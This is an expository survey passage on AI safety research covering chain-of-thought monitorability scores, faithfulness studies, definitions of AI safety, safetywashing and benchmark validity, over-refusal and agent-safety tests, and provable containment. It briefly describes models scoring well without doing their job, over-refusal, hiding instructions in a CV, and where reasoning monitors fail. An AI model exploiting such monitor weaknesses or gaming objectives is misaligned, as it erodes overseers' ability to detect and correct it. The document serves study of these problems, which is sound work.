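Here $\text{TNR}_0$ and $\text{TNR}_1$ are the monitor's true negative rates without and with the hint, meaning how often it correctly raises no flag. Suppose a hint raises the share of hinted answers from 20% to 50%, so $e = 0.6$. If the monitor flags 45% of the hinted answers, its detection score is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. With true negative rates of 95% and 90%, the overall score is about 0.69.

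The formula rewards a monitor for flagging enough answers, because nobody can tell which particular answers the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that whether an answer would have occurred without the hint is a counterfactual, while the score uses only what researchers can observe. Chance performance therefore depends on the strength of the hint. In the example above, a monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.42. If the hint had raised the share only from 45% to 50%, a monitor that flagged 10% of cases at random would score 0.90. A score on this scale means little without a random monitor's score for comparison. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) leaves out hints that change behaviour in fewer than 5% of cases, but this helps only with the weakest hints.

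Other researchers use "monitorability" to mean different things. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the detection part of the formula without the part about false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) assess whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer, neither of which involves detecting a behaviour. The leading models they tested at Google DeepMind scored high on both.

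### Measuring both on the same models

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to reason more briefly and measured faithfulness and monitorability before and after. Faithfulness, measured by NSG, fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Monitorability mostly held up, except when training shortened the reasoning very heavily. This difference makes sense if admitting to a hint takes one sentence, while explaining a medical judgement takes many.

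Most of the fall in faithfulness had little to do with the models' written reasoning. One model originally predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its reasoning reflected this. After training, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers had become erratic, and its NSG on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. No explanation could have made those answers fully predictable. NSG therefore measures both how consistent a model's answers are and how accurately its reasoning explains them, but faithfulness ordinarily means only the second.

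Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for cases where written reasoning has one of these properties without the other. In the first case, the model DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security flaws. Removing a pattern of internal activity linked to identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which suggests that this step in the written reasoning played a part in the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the correct answers, graded the analyses accurately only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

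In the second case, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority, while seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have added nothing.

Neither case clearly shows one property without the other. In the first, the evidence of faithfulness is partial and statistically borderline, and the jury had to judge whether a technical argument was sound, which is harder than noticing a hint. In the second, it is unknown whether the reasoning is faithful. The two cases still support the paper's more modest conclusion that evidence for one property does not establish the other.

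### Whether the new term settled the dispute

Monitorability settled a practical part of the argument because researchers can measure it without knowing what the model's true reasoning was. They can plant a hint, record which runs contained it and count a monitor's mistakes. The concept also explains how Anthropic and METR could study the same model and form such different impressions.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities, whereas Li and colleagues say it depends on the monitor. Li and colleagues seem right, since the jury failed at a task on which two human experts agreed moderately well. A monitorability score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, monitor, behaviour and set of cases, and could change if any of these changed.

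Faithfulness also matters when people want to find problems they have not thought of. Nobody can measure how well a monitor detects a behaviour that nobody has specified, so using written reasoning for this purpose still means assuming that it is broadly faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

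Li and colleagues want researchers to state which property they are claiming, what text the monitor saw, and which links between computation, reasoning and verdict they tested and which they assumed. Under that rule, the bank could report how often a monitor noticed a manager's influence that testers had planted. It would have to state that it is assuming the reasoning would also reveal a bias that nobody had planted.

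## Safety: competing definitions and attempts to measure it

Researchers disagree about what "AI safety" covers. Some use the term for protection against any harm that AI causes, and others only for protection against accidents or catastrophes. They therefore disagree about whether a bank that reads a model's reasoning for signs of bias is doing safety work. The choice of definition affects which research gets funding and what companies test before they release a model.

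### Four definitions and a hiring model

Engineering standards commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Engineers list hazards (conditions that could lead to harm) and rate each one by the severity and likelihood of the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers then express "acceptable" as a target probability of dangerous failure. Because the definition allows some risk, someone has to set that target.

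*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2017) defines safety as the reduction of uncertainty as well as risk. A casino takes risks with known odds, but a designer whose training data include few people from some group doesn't know the odds of harm to that group. Under this definition, that uncertainty makes the system less safe.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) set much of the field's early technical agenda. It focuses on accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. Examples include a robot that breaks things in its path and a system that finds a way to score well without doing its job.

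In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the broadest definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This defines a field of research, so it provides no test for whether a particular model is safe.

Suppose an employer's hiring model wrongly rejects 15% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men. The model may have learned this disparity from prejudiced past decisions, or the employer may have requested it.

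| Definition | The model learned to discriminate | The employer asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from unacceptable risk | Unsafe if severity and likelihood exceed the accepted limit | Same test |
| Low risk and low uncertainty | Unsafe if the risk is too high or too poorly known | Same test |
| Absence of accidents | A safety problem | Deliberate misuse, so outside the definition |
| Research that aims to reduce harm | Work to prevent it is safety research | Work to prevent it is safety research |

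Under the engineering definition, whether the model counts as safe depends on the limit chosen. An employer that accepts wrongful rejection rates of up to 20% in every group would call the model safe, even though it wrongly rejects women at three times the rate for men. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) considers a related hazard, a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as occasional. Another assessor could reasonably choose different ratings.

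Uncertainty matters most for small groups. If the employer tests the model on 30 qualified applicants with a disability and it wrongly rejects none of them, its true rate of wrongful rejection for this group could still be nearly 10%. Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition, this uncertainty would be a safety problem even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

Discrimination is also hard to fit into a definition based on harm. If an employer with 100 jobs to fill stops discriminating against women, it will hire more of the qualified women and fewer men, but the number of disappointed applicants will stay the same. Someone who counts only lost jobs would see no reduction in harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that the debate over whether fairness can be measured affects whether work on fairness counts as harm reduction. They also place some questions outside AI safety, such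 as whether the employer has legitimate authority to let a machine decide whom to hire.

### How wide to draw the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend their definition against two narrower ones. Many researchers in practice reserve "AI safety" for catastrophic harm from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. The first definition leaves out most work on existing models, although the same cause can produce small and large harms. For example, a language model writes both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training text. The second leaves out theoretical work, such as whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

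Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would lead to less harm, because funders would judge every project by how much harm it prevents. This is close to true by construction. Funders would not need a definition to help them if they could compare a common, moderate harm with an unlikely catastrophe, and if they can't, they might neglect the catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still get priority wherever it deserved it.

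AI safety and ethics specialists collaborate mostly within their own fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 conference papers and classify them as safety, ethics or a mixture. Of the collaborations they counted among safety and ethics specialists, 83.1% were between two people in the same field, compared with about half if they had mixed at random.

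### A system that does what its owner wants

People also use "alignment" almost interchangeably with "safety", which Khlaaf argues is a mistake with practical consequences. In engineering, a system requirement specifies what a system should do to meet somebody's needs, and a safety requirement limits the harm it may do in the process. In one of her examples, the system requirement for a self-driving car is to move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared.

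Khlaaf classes alignment with human values as a system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. In her account, safety has to cover harm that comes from the intention itself. For example, an employer might want staff who will stay for ten years, and a model might predict this accurately by marking down women who seem likely to have children. The model would do what the employer intended and still harm the women it rejects. Khlaaf says that developers who equate safety with meeting the system's intent have been able to "abdicate safety".

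Alignment researchers can answer that the relevant values include those of the applicants, so a model that harms them is misaligned even if the employer is pleased with it. Khlaaf anticipates this and replies that well-meant specifications also cause unforeseen harm, so developers need a separate risk assessment anyway. She is right, but alignment researchers can also answer that writing down a safety requirement does not make a learning system follow it. A system that pursues some other goal may break the rule whenever doing so helps. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that harm from autonomous agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. For such systems, alignment may be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

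The answer about applicants' values works only if researchers say whose values they mean, and often they don't. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined 281 papers on aligning language models with social expectations. When annotators recorded the behaviour each paper aimed to produce, they most often chose the label "underspecified". The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some of the full papers may be clearer.

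### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. They compare this to protecting a message from accidental errors and from tampering. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental errors. But an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum, so protection against attackers requires a code that depends on a secret key.

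Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from the world. Under either distinction, an applicant who hides instructions to the hiring model in the text of a CV creates a security problem. The classifications differ for an employer who asks for a discriminatory model. This falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of safety because the harm is intended, and seems to fall outside their definition of security because nobody has attacked the system. For Khlaaf it is a safety problem, because the system is harming people.

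Governments have also changed their vocabulary. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Security" in the British institute's name covers more than protecting AI systems from attack. It refers mainly to crime and national security, including the use of AI to develop weapons. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use as a safety risk, so the same work on weapons can be classed as either safety or security.

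### Safetywashing

Developers usually report safety as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether these scores measure anything besides a model's general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $m$ models with no ties,

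$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5%.

| Benchmark (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
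|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench: giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs: avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks: resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy: not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

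Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely correlated with general capability. They recommended reporting this correlation for every new benchmark.

How a score is calculated can matter more than what it is meant to measure. For example, a model is well calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A popular measure of this, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had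 20.1%.

The study does not show that benchmarks highly correlated with capability fail to measure safety, since a more capable medical model may harm fewer patients. Ren and colleagues wanted to identify safety progress that would not come from scaling up alone, which is a sensible aim for a research funder but a strange definition of safety for a patient. They acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. The weapons test correlates with capability about as strongly as ETHICS does, but negatively. It meets their criterion because a company can't raise its score by building a more capable model.

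### What later studies found

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared benchmarks that had passed this test and found that most correlated very weakly with one another, apart from three jailbreak benchmarks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They tested for convergent and discriminant validity by comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks labelled as measuring bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content often disagreed with others under the same label. Benchmarks with the same answer format tended to agree more than benchmarks of the same concept. The researchers don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because bias may be several different things.

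Their clearest example is BBQ, a bias test whose accuracy score is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. An employer who chose a hiring model for its high BBQ accuracy could therefore be choosing a model that reasons better rather than one that is less biased.

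A model could do well on refusal tests by refusing harmless requests too, so developers created tests of this over-refusal. The two kinds of test ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as expected if the new tests measure what the old ones missed.

Tests of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, have problems of their own. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

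$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Wang and colleagues tested 18 models on R-Judge and on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. They calculate AgentHarm's safety score as one minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. This is the reverse of safetywashing, because a lack of capability is counted as safety. They also found a strong trade-off between the two tests among their first seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18. Small samples are a weakness of much of this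 research. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 agent benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks cover many risks but their methods are still immature.

### From pass rates to risk

These scores still do not measure risk the way engineers do. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled justification for the levels.

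Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often people make that type of request. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Self-harm came up in about 500 of every million real queries and hateful content in about 1,400. This gives 11 unrefused self-harm requests and 69 unrefused hateful ones per million queries, so failures on hateful content appear about six times as common. But anyone who thinks an answer encouraging self-harm is ten times as bad as a hateful one would still rank self-harm as the greater risk. The calculation also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test ones.

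### Proving a bound on harm

A model that passes every test may still fail in a situation that nobody tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving a limit on the probability of harm instead. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Using the world model, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or proves a bound on the probability that it fails to.

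Take an AI system that sets a patient's insulin dose once an hour. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below a dangerous level. The world model would predict blood sugar from doses, meals and exercise, and the verifier would prove that no dose the system can choose takes the prediction below the limit. The remaining risk is that the world model is wrong. If the chance of that is at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then

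$$P(\text{the specification holds in reality}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, if the world model is wrong at most once in 100,000 doses, the bound is 0.916, which allows up to an 8.4% chance of dangerously low blood sugar. At one error in a million, the maximum chance falls to 0.9%. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is close to $1 - n\varepsilon$ when $n\varepsilon$ is small, the risks roughly add up over time, much as privacy budgets do. The true risk may be lower, because many errors would do no harm.

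Finding $\varepsilon$ is difficult. Keeping the yearly risk below 1% requires an error rate of about one in 870,000. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, the developers would need about 2.6 million doses without an error, or roughly 300 patients for a year. The result would apply only to patients similar to those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize ordinary safety testing for relying on this kind of similarity, and the developers' guarantee relies on it too unless they have some other basis for $\varepsilon$.

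### Where the undefined part goes

The proof covers only what is in the specification. An insulin system could keep blood sugar above the lower limit by giving too little insulin, which would harm the patient in another way. A designer can add an upper limit, but a proof can't reveal what else the designer forgot, which is the problem of incompleteness again. The hiring model is even harder to specify, because "never discriminate" requires someone to choose a definition of fairness. Similarly, "never cause harm" requires a definition of harm.

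Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that a proxy for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. Designers could use cautious specifications that rule out more than necessary, and AI systems could suggest specifications and look for flaws in them. Some useful properties are narrow enough to state now, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

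They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because such a system needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every way in which things could go wrong, in a form that people can check. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs makes the assumptions explicit. This makes a guarantee easier to criticize, an advantage that Amsterdam's written fairness standard also had, but it doesn't make the guarantee stronger.

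Progress since 2024 has been mostly in narrow guarantees. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), experts listed proofs of security properties as work still to do and ranked them ninth among the most important tasks. One such proof would show that a system cannot copy data out without permission.

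*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software around an AI system instead of the system itself. It assumes that the AI might attempt any action and uses a computer to check that the surrounding software blocks the forbidden ones. The guarantee therefore holds however capable or badly aligned the AI is, much as differential privacy holds whatever an attacker knows. It depends on the assumption that the actions in the proof correspond to real effects outside the software, and it covers only actions that somebody has thought to forbid. An employer could use such software to stop a hiring model from emailing applicants' records to strangers, but the model could still rank qualified women below less qualified men.
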